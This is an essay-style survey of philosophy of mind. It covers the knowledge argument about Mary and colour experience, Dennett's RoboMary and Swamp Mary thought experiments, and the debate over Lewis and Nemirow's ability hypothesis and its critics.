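- A thought is about something because the two share a structure, or because the thought describes it.
- A thought is about whatever *would* cause thoughts of that kind, even if something else caused this one.

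The carpet-sample and actual-cause theories cannot apply to Swamp Mary, because she is not experiencing red and never has. The other two theories are difficult for the dualists Mandik has in mind, who believe that qualia are simple and have no physical effects. A simple quality has no structure for a thought to share, and a quality with no physical effects would not cause a brain state in any circumstances. Mandik thinks physicalists can explain far more easily how Swamp Mary knows what red is like. He then argues that if her brain state can represent facts about the look of red, nothing prevents the original Mary from deducing those facts.

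This is a better use of Swamp Mary than Dennett's, because it does not assume that Jackson's argument depends on the experience requirement. Dualists can still avoid Mandik's conclusion, but their options have drawbacks. They can deny that Swamp Mary knows anything about red, even though her brain is just like that of someone who does. Or they can say that qualia affect the brain, and give up the principle that physical causes are enough to explain every physical event.

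### Where does the experience end?

Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, agrees that Dennett's argument is flawed, but does not think the flaw is simply that Dennett uses "knows" in two different senses. He argues that the flaw "goes to the heart of functionalism", and thinks it depends on whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what makes up a person's experience. Alter considers Beaton's objection related to his own, but notes that Beaton, unlike him, assumes a version of the ability hypothesis.

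The rule for Locked RoboMary forbids her to have a colour experience but allows her all the effects that one would have had on her. This makes sense only if there is a line between the experience and its effects, which conflicts with Dennett's claim to Otto that there is no such line. If Dennett is right, a critic can ask why state B is not at least partly an experience of red, since it includes so many of the reactions that supposedly make up the look of red.

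Dennett could answer that state B is only what an experience of red leaves behind. People who know what red is like spend most of their time in such states without seeing anything red. This answer works well for the small robot's recognition code, but less well for her raised alertness, which is part of how she is reacting to the tomato now. Dennett describes state A as Locked RoboMary's *total* response, so state B presumably includes reactions of both kinds. If there is no fact about where an experience ends and its effects begin, there may be no fact about whether she has broken the rule. That is consistent with Dennett's theory, but it makes her a poor example of someone who knows what red is like without having experienced it.

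Physicalists who want to separate the look of a colour from people's reactions to it face a problem too. Many of them accept that two people could have inverted colour experiences without any detectable difference in behaviour. Beaton (2009), in *Qualia and Introspection*, argues that this assumption rules out the standard forms of scientific explanation for qualia. He agrees with Chalmers that anyone who makes it should accept that physicalism is false.

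### What the robot can do and Mary cannot

Dennett says it is obvious how RoboMary could use her knowledge of colour vision but "far from obvious" how Mary could use hers. He blames Jackson's story, which he thinks discourages people from even trying to imagine Mary's task. But RoboMary can also change her own memory directly, whereas Mary, like other people, cannot rewire her brain at will, however much neuroscience she knows.

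Another Mark 19 might have all of Locked RoboMary's knowledge, including the complete model of herself, but no way to alter her own reactions. She could calculate state B but not enter it. If Dennett's theory of experience is right, she would still know what seeing red is like, and entering state B would only enable her to react accordingly. Dennett needs to make this claim about Mary, but his story about Locked RoboMary doesn't support it, because Locked RoboMary does enter state B.

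If this other robot does not know what seeing red is like, Dennett is wrong about Mary, but physicalism may still be true. The robot may know every fact and lack only a physical state that an engineer could easily give her. This would fit Lewis and Nemirow's view that Mary lacks abilities, not facts. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers groups Lewis with Dennett because both reject the non-deducibility claim. Lewis can reject that claim and still accept that no amount of calculation would have let either robot know what seeing red is like.

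## What does the ability hypothesis of Lewis and Nemirow say?

Nemirow developed the ability hypothesis before Jackson had published anything about Mary. He presented it in his 1979 doctoral thesis at Stanford and, more briefly, in a 1980 review of *Mortal Questions*, the book in which Nagel reprinted his article about bats. He replied to Nagel that understanding an experience is being able to put oneself, at will, into a state that represents it. On this view, people who can picture red at will understand what seeing red is like. They cannot pass this understanding on in words, but the same is true of other abilities to put oneself into a state at will, such as Nemirow's example of wiggling one's ears.

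Lewis defended the idea in a talk at La Trobe University in Melbourne in July 1981, which he later developed into *What Experience Teaches* (1988). In *Philosophical Papers* (1983), he gave a short version in a postscript to an article about pain and credited Nemirow with the detailed defence.

The postscript starts by agreeing with people who believe in qualia that pain is a feeling. They complain that functionalists forget this. Lewis replies that functionalists don't deny it, because pain's causal role includes making people judge that they are in pain and enabling them to recognise it when it returns. His opponent then argues that if you have never tasted Vegemite, a yeast-based spread, you don't know what it is like to taste it. No amount of physical or functional information will help, but you find out when you taste it. The opponent concludes that tasting it gives you a special sort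 of information, which Lewis calls *phenomenal information*, and that qualia are what this information is about.

Lewis agrees that lessons could not teach anyone what Vegemite tastes like, and that people who try it learn this. But he denies that this knowledge is information of any sort, and says that phenomenal information and its supposed subject matter do not exist.

### Which abilities?

Nemirow and Lewis define knowing what an experience is like slightly differently. In a 1990 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nemirow equates it with a single ability, "knowing how to imagine having the experience".

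In 1983 Lewis listed the abilities to recognise the experience, to imagine it, and to predict one's own behaviour "by means of imaginative experiments". For example, people who know what Vegemite tastes like can easily predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. The reference to imagination matters because Mary, while still in her room, could presumably make such predictions about colours by calculating what her brain would do, but she could not make them by imagining the colours. In 1988 Lewis listed the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience.

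The two definitions may have different implications for someone who recognises Vegemite instantly but can never call the taste to mind. Nemirow's implies that this person does not know what tasting Vegemite is like, at least when not eating it. The answer is less clear on Lewis's definition, because the person has one of the abilities he lists but lacks another. Critics have built counterexamples from cases like this.

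Cath (2024), in *Knowing what it is like and the three “Rs”*, argues that Lewis's conditions need more detail, since the imagining has to be accurate. Cath describes Eric, an American who imagines Vegemite as a sweet spread that tastes like liquorice because his Australian friends gave him false information. Eric can, in a sense, imagine eating Vegemite, but not accurately.

The ability required is to imagine the experience itself, not just to imagine *that* something is true of it. Before trying the New Zealand ice cream flavour goody gumdrops, you can imagine that it tastes a bit like bubble gum. After eating some, you can normally imagine the taste itself. According to Cath, Lewis meant this second kind of imagining, because he used "what the experience is like" as a name for the experience, so that imagining what smelling a skunk is like is just imagining smelling a skunk.

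In *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, Stoljar explains why Lewis could call a set of abilities knowledge. "Mary knows what it is like to see red" can mean that she knows the answer to a question or that she knows a type of experience. Stoljar thinks Lewis was mainly interested in the second meaning. While still in her room, Mary can answer many questions about seeing red, but she does not yet know the experience.

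This brings Lewis closer to Conee, who holds that Mary becomes acquainted with the experience. But Lewis explains knowing an experience entirely in terms of what the person can do. Cath points out that Conee could accept the abilities as an account of how people *keep* this knowledge once the experience is over.

### Information as ruling out possibilities

Lewis's denial that Mary gains information is easy to misunderstand, because he uses "information" in a narrow sense. To gain information is to rule out possibilities that were open before. Suppose that someone has eaten the last slice of a cake. The suspects are Ann, Ben and Carl, and the culprit acted alone on either Friday evening or Saturday morning, so there are six possibilities. (The example is not Lewis's.)

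| What you learn | What it rules out | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|
| Ben was abroad on both days | Ben on Friday, Ben on Saturday | 4 |
| The slice was still there at midnight on Friday | Ann on Friday, Carl on Friday | 2 |
| Ann slept until noon on Saturday | Ann on Saturday | 1 |
| A friend repeats all this in Russian | Nothing | 1 |

You now know that Carl ate the cake on Saturday morning. You may learn some Russian from the Russian version and come to think about the cake in new words, but you learn nothing more about who ate it.

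For Lewis, the possibilities are *possible worlds*, complete ways that everything might have been. Mary's lessons rule out every world that differs physically from ours. According to what Lewis calls the *hypothesis of phenomenal information*, more than one world still remains. In one, seeing a ripe tomato is like what it is actually like for us, while in another, every atom is in the same place but seeing the tomato is like something else. When Mary sees the tomato, she learns what seeing red is like by discovering which world is hers.

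### Why a physicalist has to reject phenomenal information

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) compares the physicalist's world to a picture made of a million pixels, each either light or dark. The picture may have properties as a whole, such as showing a face, but two pictures cannot differ in these properties if all their pixels match. Lewis thinks that everything else in the world, including minds, depends in this way on the arrangement of fundamental physical properties.

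Physicalists usually claim only that our world contains nothing non-physical, not that nothing non-physical could exist. A world could match ours physically and also contain ghostly stuff that has no effect on the rest. Lewis's exact definition of physicalism therefore leaves out worlds with fundamental properties that ours lacks. If physicalism is true, any two of the remaining worlds that are physically alike are alike in every way. None of them matches ours physically but differs in what seeing red is like, so Mary cannot be learning which of them she lives in.

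The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Lewis's main argument as a choice between two hypotheses. The hypothesis of phenomenal information contradicts physicalism. The ability hypothesis is compatible with physicalism and, Lewis claims, explains everything that phenomenal information would explain, so he concludes that we should prefer it.

This argument is unlikely to persuade a dualist, who will not count a conflict with physicalism against a theory. But Lewis is defending physicalism against an argument meant to refute it. If Mary's story makes just as much sense without phenomenal information, it does not show that physicalism is false.

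There may be more than two hypotheses to choose from. A physicalist such as Loar would say that Mary learns something that the physical facts already settled, although she could not have deduced it from them. Lewis answers that if this kind of gap showed that minds were more than physical, it would show the same about boiling, because the fact that a liquid is boiling does not follow a priori from a description of its particles either. He thinks, as Jackson does about water, that the conclusion does follow once we add more of the physical truth, including the facts that settle what "boiling" refers to.

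If the same is true of "seeing red", Mary's complete physical information already implies everything there is to know about it, and physicalists cannot adopt Loar's position. If it isn't, they can adopt it as a third option. Lewis's argument therefore depends on his view of deduction as well as on physicalism.

Stoljar objects to Lewis's 1988 dismissal of the hypothesis of phenomenal information as a "gratuitous metaphysical gloss" on the facts. He argues that Mary's story impresses people who have no particular metaphysical views, and that it would be surprising if they had all read the same dubious theory into it.

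Stoljar finds a better diagnosis in a 1995 paper in which Lewis asks whether a materialist should believe in qualia. Lewis claims that, on our ordinary idea of experience, anyone who has an experience knows its essence, or exactly what it is. If experiences are brain states, this is false, since people can be in pain without knowing anything about brains. Lewis thinks brain states fit the rest of our ordinary idea well enough to deserve the name "experiences" anyway. On this account, people find it obvious that Mary learns a fact because they expect the experience of red to reveal its essence to her. Stoljar doubts, however, that ordinary thinking includes such a strong claim.

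Lewis's theory of knowledge seems to reintroduce the claim. In 1996 he wrote that a person's evidence rules out every possibility except those in which their experience and memory exactly match their actual ones. Robert Stalnaker and Wolfgang Schwarz noticed an awkward consequence. Suppose pain is a certain brain state, and I am in pain. If an experience can match mine only by being that brain state, then I am in that state in every possibility my evidence leaves open. I would therefore know that I am in it just by being in pain, however little I knew about neurons.

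Stoljar replies that Lewis can count two experiences as matching if they have the same causal role. Then my pain does not rule out worlds in which a different physical state, or even a non-physical one, plays the role of pain. So I can be in pain without knowing what pain is made of. This answers the objection and fits Lewis's view that we pick out experiences by their causes and effects.

### Would phenomenal information do anything?

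Lewis also argued in *What Experience Teaches* that phenomenal information would have no effects. Suppose two worlds are physically alike but differ in what it is like to see red. Every particle moves the same way in both, including the particles in Mary's lips. In either world, she sees the tomato and says, in the same tone of voice, "So that's what red is like", which means that what she has supposedly learned makes no difference to what she says.

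Dennett used his gremlins to make much the same complaint about Jackson's epiphenomenal qualia.

A dualist who thinks that qualia affect the brain has an answer. Two signalmen might take turns operating a railway lever and always send the train along the same route. Nobody could tell from the route which man was on duty, but the man on duty still moved the lever. Similarly, one quale might cause Mary's remark in our world, while a different quale causes the same remark in the other world under different laws. The worlds can then match physically even though qualia have effects in both.

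Defenders of Lewis can reply that Mary would still make the same remark whichever quale she had, even though phenomenal information is supposed to tell her which one she has. This is uncomfortable for the dualist but not a contradiction. The argument is strongest against people who believe in phenomenal information and also hold that physical causes are enough to explain every physical event.

### Why don't lessons help?

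Lewis's opponent says that lessons in physics and physiology cannot teach anyone the taste of Vegemite. Lewis points out that no other kind of lesson would do better. If there were non-physical things, and Mary learned all about them in a parapsychology course, she still would not know what it is like to see red. Phenomenal information would therefore have to be independent of everything that anyone could teach, which would make it much stranger than information about non-physical things such as ghosts.

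Lewis's argument against phenomenal information resembles Churchland's objection to Jackson, and a dualist can give Jackson's reply, that lectures need not convey everything about qualia. The dualist can add that strange information about qualia would be no surprise. Lewis has therefore not ruled out phenomenal information.

Lewis has shown that Mary's ignorance is not simply due to her lessons leaving out non-physical subjects. Something about lessons themselves must explain it. Dualists can borrow Chalmers's explanation that descriptions convey only structure and dynamics, and the look of red is neither. Lewis's explanation is that lessons provide information, while Mary lacks an ability. He does not find it surprising that lessons can't teach such abilities, and asks "who would have thought that they could".

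Lessons do give people some abilities. Someone who reads the instructions for folding a paper aeroplane may then be able to fold one, and someone who learns a rule for long division can divide large numbers. Lewis still needs to explain why the ability to imagine red is different.

### A data bank with a pattern recogniser

Lewis explains this with a two-part machine, which he compares to a clock radio. One part is a smart data bank, which stores what it is told, reasons with it and answers questions. The other part recognises patterns. When someone shows it a pattern, it makes a sort of template and compares later patterns with it.

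Suppose, for example, that the patterns are black and white squares on an eight-by-eight grid. An operator types in the colour of each of the 64 squares of a new pattern. The machine can now compute from its data bank how many squares are black, whether the pattern is symmetrical and how it differs from every other pattern on file. But if the operator holds the pattern up to the machine's camera, the recogniser does not respond, because it has no template for that pattern. It makes one from this first showing and then recognises the pattern at once whenever it is shown again.

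The data bank held a full description of the pattern from the start, so seeing the pattern gave the machine no new information about it. Lewis concludes that the machine lacked an ability, not information. It could not use its description to recognise the pattern because it has no component that turns descriptions into templates, and a machine of this kind need not have one. Lewis suggests that people "might be rather like that".

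If so, that explains why lessons about colour differ from lessons in folding paper. Someone reading folding instructions can already turn sentences into hand movements, but Mary may have no way to turn sentences about neurons into an image of red.

The machine is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a gap like Mary's must be a gap in the physical facts. It has a complete description of a pattern but can't recognise the pattern until it has been shown it, and nobody would conclude from this that the pattern has a non-physical feature. But the example does not show that Mary's gap is of the same kind. Lewis says only that we might be like the machine, and a believer in qualia will say that Mary gains a template and also finds out what red looks like.

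Lewis adds in brackets that the machine does lack "information in usable form". This is close to Loar's view that Mary gets to know an old fact in a new way, but Lewis holds that the new form rules out no further possibilities.

Lewis also does not claim that the missing component is impossible. An engineer could add a program that makes templates from descriptions, and then lessons would be enough, as RoboMary's studies are enough for her. On his view, Mary's inability to do this is just a fact about how people are built.

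An engineer could also copy a template from another machine. Lewis allows for something similar in people. He has his opponent say that you will never know what Vegemite tastes like unless you taste it, or someone artificially produces in you the experience or "counterfeit traces of it". Lewis does not object to this exception, and he has no reason to, because someone who can imagine and recognise the taste has those abilities however they came by them. According to Cath, Lewis held only that people need the experience, or a relevantly similar one, in normal circumstances.

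The ability hypothesis does not include the requirement that Dennett attacks, that a person must have seen red to know what seeing red is like. If lightning gives Swamp Mary the same brain as someone who has seen red, she has the same abilities, so Lewis can say that she knows what seeing red is like.

### Does Mary learn any facts at all?

Lewis wrote that knowing what an experience is like "isn't knowing-that. It's knowing-how". Many philosophers have taken him to mean that Mary gains no factual knowledge at all. On this reading, he would be wrong if she gained even one piece of it.

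Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, argues that this is a misreading. Lewis denied only that Mary gains information in his narrow sense, and he accepted that she may learn other things:

- She comes to know that she is seeing colours *now*. She could not have known this in her room because it was not yet true.
- She can point inwardly to an experience, think that *this* is an experience of red, and wonder whether other people have the same kind when they look at tomatoes.
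- She may gain new concepts, and with them new ways of thinking about facts that she already knew.

Lewis thought none of this was what we mean by knowing what it is like to see red. You can know what it is like without seeing red now, so the knowledge cannot be the ability to think about a present experience as "this". He also thought new concepts were not enough to explain Mary's progress. People who learn Russian presumably gain new mental representations too, but nobody thinks there are special facts that only Russian speakers can know.

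Schwarz notes that the comparison with Russian assumes that Mary's new concepts could in principle be translated into her old ones, as Russian words can into English. Defenders of phenomenal concepts deny this. Lewis's argument against them therefore depends on his view that facts about experience follow a priori from the physical facts.

Schwarz's reading fits *Reduction of Mind*, where Lewis says that Mary gains know-how and mentions other physicalists who say that she gains new relations of acquaintance or new means of representation. He adds that these proposals "need not be taken as rival alternatives". The important point for a physicalist is that Mary does not rule out any worlds that her physical information had left open.

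The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Janet Levin that seems to fail for a similar reason. Levin pointed out in 1986 that when someone shows us an unfamiliar colour, we learn facts about how similar it is to other colours and how it affects our state of mind. Tye replied that the ability hypothesis allows for this, as long as people could also learn these facts in some other way. Mary presumably had already learned them from her books.

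Schwarz concludes that critics have two ways to refute Lewis. The first is to show that someone could have the abilities without knowing what the experience is like, or know what it is like without having the abilities. The second is to show that nobody can gain the abilities without ruling out possible worlds. A reader objected in the comments that a dualist needs to show only that Mary rules out some possible worlds, even if other people could gain the abilities without doing so. Schwarz agreed.

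*Neo-Lewisian perspectives on consciousness and information*, a recent preprint, goes further than Schwarz and revises the hypothesis itself. It describes Mary's new abilities as abilities to direct her attention in new ways, and accepts that learning what colours are like gives her new information. A physicalist can accept this if "information" has a broader meaning than Lewis gave it, but Lewis thought that no physicalist could accept it in his own sense of the word.

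## Is knowing what an experience is like just a set of abilities?

If Lewis and Nemirow are right that knowing what an experience is like is just having certain abilities, nobody could have the knowledge without the abilities, or vice versa. Critics have looked for counterexamples of both kinds, mostly in imagined cases but also in real people.

### People who cannot picture colours

In Conee's version of the story, Mary has no visual imagination. Conee thinks that when she leaves her room and gazes at a ripe tomato, she plainly knows what it is like to see red, although she can never imagine it. He concluded that this knowledge requires only noticing the experience while having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar example, about someone staring at something green, to Conee and Alter.

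Nemirow answered this and other objections in a 2007 article defending the hypothesis. He suggested that Conee, by taking away all of Mary's ability to imagine colour, "may have inadvertently denied her the knowledge at issue". When we say that ordinary people looking at a tomato know what it is like to see it, we assume they can also picture it. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, finds this reply weak, because Conee already accepts that the knowledge and the abilities normally go together and denies only that they have to.

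Some real people are rather like Conee's Mary. People with aphantasia cannot form visual images at will, or form only poor ones. Cath gives the example of a sighted person with aphantasia whose mother is away. This person cannot picture her face but will recognise it when she returns, and won't be surprised by how it looks. That combination seems common. Cath cites a 2023 study by Monzel and colleagues, which found only small deficits in visual recognition among people with aphantasia, and no increased rate of prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces.

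The study measured recognition, not knowledge of what seeing a face is like, so it cannot settle the question. But it would be strange to say that people with aphantasia stop knowing what red looks like whenever they close their eyes. This is a serious problem for Nemirow, who equates knowing what an experience is like with being able to imagine it. Lewis can point out that people with aphantasia can still recognise the experience.

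In 2000, Michael Tye described a harder case for Lewis, in which Mary sees a very specific shade of red but, once she looks away, cannot imagine it, remember it or tell it from similar shades. Tye thinks she knew what seeing it was like while she was looking. Coleman (2009), in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, rejects the hypothesis but defends it against this objection, replying that Mary may have had all three abilities while she was looking and lost them straight afterwards. That is consistent, but if she can imagine the shade only while she is looking at it, that ability is hard to distinguish from seeing it.

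The ability to remember is the one Lewis can most easily drop from his account. Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, points out that nobody seeing a shade for the first time can remember an earlier experience of it, so a theory that required memory would make it impossible to find out what anything is like. In 1995 Lewis mentioned only recognising and imagining. He also allowed that people could gain the knowledge by magic, and they would have no earlier experience to remember.

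### Martha and the missing shade

Conee also tried to show that someone could have the ability to imagine an experience without knowing what it is like. His example is Martha, who is very good at picturing shades between ones she has seen. She has seen burgundy and fire red but never cherry red, and someone tells her that cherry red is midway between them. She can now imagine cherry red whenever she likes, but she hasn't done so yet. Conee says she doesn't know what seeing cherry red is like until she imagines it.

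Raymont tells a similar story about Sally, who asks for mauve wallpaper. The shop sells three shades but has samples of only two, so the clerk suggests she imagine a shade in between. Sally could easily do so but never bothers.

A defender of Nemirow might say that Sally's ability differs from ours because she has to work from the other two shades, just as someone who could buy a mansion if they had the money lacks Bill Gates's ability to buy one. Raymont answers that the would-be buyer has to get the money first and then buy the mansion, whereas for Sally, working from the two samples is the same act as imagining the third shade. Nemirow had also listed this kind of interpolation among the normal ways of visualising a colour.

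Raymont seems right about Sally, but an ability theorist could revise the hypothesis to count only abilities that draw on a stored trace of the experience, like the templates in Lewis's machine. Sally has no trace of the missing mauve and has to construct one on the spot. Similarly, if two people can tell you the square root of 1,764, one because she remembers that it is 42 and the other because he can work it out, only the first knew the answer before you asked.

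Raymont considers a related fix, which would require people to be able to recognise an experience directly, without comparing it with others. He objects that he knows what Creemore beer tastes like but sometimes has to pause and think of other beers before he can identify it. This objection doesn't affect an ability theorist who requires only a stored trace, since Raymont has a trace of Creemore that he can consult, even if slowly.

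Raymont's story about Ed is more of a challenge to the ability hypothesis. A brain scientist alters Ed's brain so that he can picture aquamarine, which he has never seen. Later, while choosing wallpaper to go with his new furniture, Ed imagines different colours until he finds one that suits it, which happens to be aquamarine. According to Raymont, Ed did not know what seeing aquamarine was like until that moment, though he had been able to imagine it all along.

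But Ed is much like Swamp Mary, so it is hard to accept both Raymont's view of Ed and Alter's view that Swamp Mary knew what seeing red was like before she saw it. Lewis allowed for "counterfeit traces" of an experience, so he can say that Ed and Swamp Mary both know what it is like.

Raymont also argues that knowing what an experience is like is not the ability to recognise it. In the seventeenth century William Molyneux asked whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight if he suddenly became able to see. Locke thought he could not, but Leibniz thought he could. If Leibniz was right, the man could recognise the visual experience of a cube before he had ever had one, and so before he knew what it was like.

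Raymont supports Leibniz with two pieces of evidence. A man known as S.B., who gained his sight as an adult, could read capital letters by sight without any training. He had been taught capitals, but not lower-case letters, by touch from wooden blocks at a school for the blind. In 1979 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton gave 29-day-old infants one of two differently shaped pacifiers to suck without letting them see it. When the infants later saw both, they tended to look longer at the one they had sucked.

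The evidence is mixed, however. Oliver Sacks described a patient called Virgil who, after surgery restored his sight, could recognise capital letters but not squares or circles. *The Ability Hypothesis*, an empirically based defence of Lewis and Nemirow, also argues that this kind of recognition depends on earlier experience, and so on knowing what something is like. The infants, for example, knew how the pacifier felt. Raymont accepts that his argument does not apply to colours, which nobody can perceive by touch, but Lewis meant his theory to cover experiences of shape too.

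Raymont concludes that Lewis's list of abilities fails however we read it. If people need all three abilities, nobody can find out what a new experience is like when they first have it. If any one ability is enough, Sally knows what the missing mauve looks like. Lewis could avoid both results by dropping memory from the list and requiring a stored trace, but then he would be explaining the knowledge partly by what is in people's brains, not only by what they can do.

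### Tye's mixed account

Tye agreed that people can know what an experience is like without any of Lewis's abilities. He considered replacing them with the ability to think of the experience as "this" while having it. But if Mary is distracted when she first sees red and does not attend to the colour, she has the ability to think "this is an experience of red" but does not use it. Tye denies that she yet knows what the experience is like.

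He therefore proposed two ways to know what an experience is like. While people are having the experience, they know what it is like if they attend to it and know that *this* is that experience. At other times, they know what it is like if they have Lewis's abilities. A physicalist who accepts this can reply to Jackson that Mary is thinking of a physical fact in a new way while she looks at the tomato, and that she has only some new abilities after she looks away.

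Tye's mixed account deals with Conee's Mary and with the shade that nobody can remember, but it divides something that seems continuous. When Mary closes her eyes, she seems to go on knowing the same thing, rather than exchanging factual knowledge for a set of abilities. Tye later gave up the mixed account, and in 2009 he defended Conee's view that Mary gains only acquaintance.

### Do the abilities explain the knowledge?

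Brie Gertler objected in 1999 that ability theorists have their explanation backwards. She thought their best option was to equate knowing what seeing red is like with being able to recognise experiences of red by their felt quality. But in her view, people can recognise these experiences because they know what having them is like.

The word "because" does not show that the knowledge is anything more than the abilities. We also say that someone could order dinner in Paris because she knows French, and knowing French may be nothing more than a large set of abilities. But Gertler is right that something has to explain why people usually gain the abilities to imagine red and to recognise it together. Lewis can say that seeing red leaves a trace in the brain that supports both. Some people may prefer to call the trace itself the knowledge. That would change Lewis's theory, but it would help Jackson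 only if the trace also carried information that the physical facts had left open.

Coleman thinks even a successful analysis of Mary's knowledge as a set of abilities would not answer Jackson, because the ability theorist also has to show that nobody learns a fact in acquiring those abilities. To show this, Lewis, Nemirow and the philosopher D. H. Mellor, who rejects physicalism but shares their view of this knowledge, rely on comparisons. Lewis compares what Mary gains to skill with chopsticks, Nemirow to wiggling one's ears, and Mellor to riding a bicycle. None of these can be learned from books, and nobody thinks they involve mysterious facts.

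Coleman looks more closely at how people learn physical skills. Beginners on a bicycle find that one feeling means they are about to fall and another means they are upright. Eventually they can balance by feel and use their eyes for other things. People learning to use chopsticks discover how the sticks feel when held properly. Someone learning to wiggle their ears practises in front of a mirror until they can tell by feel where their ears are. In each case, Coleman argues, people acquire the skill by learning what some new sensations are like. The comparisons therefore don't settle whether Mary learns facts, because the same question arises about learning what these sensations are like.

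One could object that a robot might ride a bicycle without feeling anything. Coleman answers that this changes the subject, because Mary is a human being and we are asking how people gain abilities. He compares the objection to saying that bats don't need to flap their wings to fly because aeroplanes don't. In an online exchange, *Phenomenal Knowledge and Abilities*, he added that the abilities rest on knowing what red is like, though he does not think Mary must have this knowledge before she gains them.

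An ability theorist can accept everything Coleman says about bicycles. Perhaps learning how toppling feels is just becoming able to recognise that feeling. If so, the skill of riding depends on another, simpler ability. Coleman's argument does show that the bicycle and chopstick examples don't support the claim that Mary learns no facts. This matters more if Lewis wants to persuade people who are undecided than if he only needs a consistent account of Mary on which physicalism is true.

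### What Mary can imagine in her room

Kind argues in *Mary's Powers of Imagination* (2019) that Mary can imagine seeing red before her release, though nearly everyone in this debate assumes she cannot. People imagine many things they have never experienced, and they often get them wrong. A pregnant woman may imagine her baby with much less hair than he turns out to have, but she has still imagined *him* and not some other baby. What people are imagining depends largely on what they intend to imagine. So if Mary tries to imagine seeing red while she is still in her room, she is imagining seeing red, however badly she does it. She cannot gain this ability on her release because she already has it.

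The obvious reply is that Mary becomes able to imagine red *correctly*. Kind examines three attempts to say what this means:

- For Mellor, people imagine an experience correctly if they do so in a way that makes them recognise it when they have it. Someone who imagines that sugar tastes like salt fails this test.
- Paul Noordhof replaces "recognise" with "identify", because people can recognise only what they have come across before.
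- Bence Nanay points out that some people who go blind late in life can still imagine red, though they can no longer recognise it. He requires only that people can tell imagining the experience apart from imagining or having any other.

Kind objects that imagination no longer plays any role in Nanay's version. Mary might produce the same images before and after her release, and the only change would be that she could now tell them apart from other images.

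Kind then presents a dilemma for anyone who relies on correct imagining. Mark Haddon, who is not autistic, has won praise for how accurately he imagined the mind of a boy who appears to be autistic in *The Curious Incident of the Dog in the Night-Time*. The animal scientist Temple Grandin designs livestock equipment by imagining what a cow would see and hear, and farms that use her equipment report calmer animals. Kind argues that a standard for correct imagining strict enough to exclude Mary will probably exclude Haddon and Grandin too, while one loose enough to include them may include Mary. And if we say that people imagine an experience correctly when their image fits their knowledge of what it is like, we can't then use correct imagining to explain that knowledge.

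Cath's account of accuracy may avoid the dilemma. On this account, an imagining is accurate to the extent that it shares the felt qualities of the experience. This definition does not mention knowledge, and it allows for degrees. Grandin has sights and sounds to draw on, so her imagining may share a good deal with the cow's experience. Mary has only greys, so hers will share very little with an experience of red. Grandin therefore knows something of what it is like to be a cow, while Mary knows next to nothing of what red is like, which is roughly what most people would say. A physicalist who adopts this account still has to hold that the shared qualities are physical, as Lewis does.

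Kind raises another objection in *What Imagination Teaches* (2018), which Martha's case supports. She proposes "turning the ability hypothesis inside out". People can sometimes find out what an experience is like *by* imagining it, as Martha would if she pictured cherry red. If being able to imagine an experience were the same as knowing what it is like, they would already know before imagining it and so could not find out this way.

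### When knowing how is knowing that

Lewis relied on the distinction between knowing-how and knowing-that, which Gilbert Ryle had made famous in 1949. According to Cath's *Knowing How* (2019), philosophers influenced by Ryle took knowing how to do something to be an ability rather than a kind of factual knowledge, and for a long time hardly anyone questioned this.

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to ride a bicycle. Suppose Hannah, who has never been on a bicycle, watches someone ride past and thinks "that is a way for me to ride a bicycle". She is right, but she still doesn't know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that a person must know the fact in a practical way, which involves having certain dispositions that Hannah lacks.

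They applied this to Lewis. If Mary learns how to imagine red, she learns that a certain method is a way to imagine red. That is a proposition, so she seems to gain factual knowledge after all.

Stoljar poses a dilemma about whether Mary knew this proposition in her room. If she did, she already knew how to imagine red, so Lewis cannot explain her apparent discovery by saying she gains know-how. If she did not, she learns a new proposition. For Lewis, that means ruling out worlds that her physical knowledge had left open, which he thinks no physicalist can allow.

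Cath (2009) suggested a solution in *The Ability Hypothesis and the New Knowledge-how*. Mary could have learned from her lectures that a certain brain process is a way for someone to imagine red, but known this only theoretically. On her release she comes to know the same proposition practically, so she enters a new state of knowledge without learning a new proposition.

Stoljar thinks Cath's reply may suit some ability theorists but not Lewis, and Cath agreed. Lewis listed six ways of missing the point of the knowledge argument, and by Stoljar's count at least four of them involve new knowledge that rules out no possible worlds. Even if Schwarz is right that Lewis allowed that Mary gains such knowledge, Lewis did not count this as learning what red is like. He therefore could not use Cath's reply without giving up part of his theory.

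Stoljar prefers to separate ability from know-how. A pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play the piano but is no longer able to. Similarly, Mary may have known how to imagine red all along and lacked only the ability. Stoljar can still call the ability she gains "knowledge", because on his reading of Lewis it amounts to knowing a type of experience.

Cath replies in the 2024 book that Mary seems to gain both. She comes to know the experience and also learns the answer to a question. She might well say that she had always wondered what seeing red was like and now she knows. People wonder about questions, so what she now has must be an answer. Yet in one sense she could have had an answer in her room. Tye imagines her looking at a picture of the brain state of someone seeing red. If physicalism is true, she can point at the picture and think, correctly, that *that* is what it is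 like to see red. She still seems not to know what it is like.

Cath concludes that Mary must learn the answer in what he calls a phenomenal way, and suggests that doing so may involve having Lewis's abilities. This brings the ability hypothesis close to the view of Loar and others that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. The abilities would then help explain what the new way is, which defenders of phenomenal concepts have found hard to agree on.

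### What remains of the hypothesis

The abilities are most plausible as an account of how people *keep* this knowledge. Cath has not eaten goody gumdrops ice cream for a long time but still knows what it tastes like. Something must have lasted since Cath last ate it, and the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise the taste are obvious candidates, as even Conee could accept. Cath adds that people who still know the *answer* to "What does it taste like?" must also be disposed to judge, when they imagine the taste, that this is how it tastes.

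Knowledge of what an experience is like may not always last. The philosopher Barbara Montero remembers that her labour pains hurt but says she can't remember what they felt like. She thinks people can recognise a pain when it returns but don't know what it is like in the meantime. Cath is less sure, because it sounds odd to say that someone who has just eaten lunch doesn't know what it is like to be hungry.

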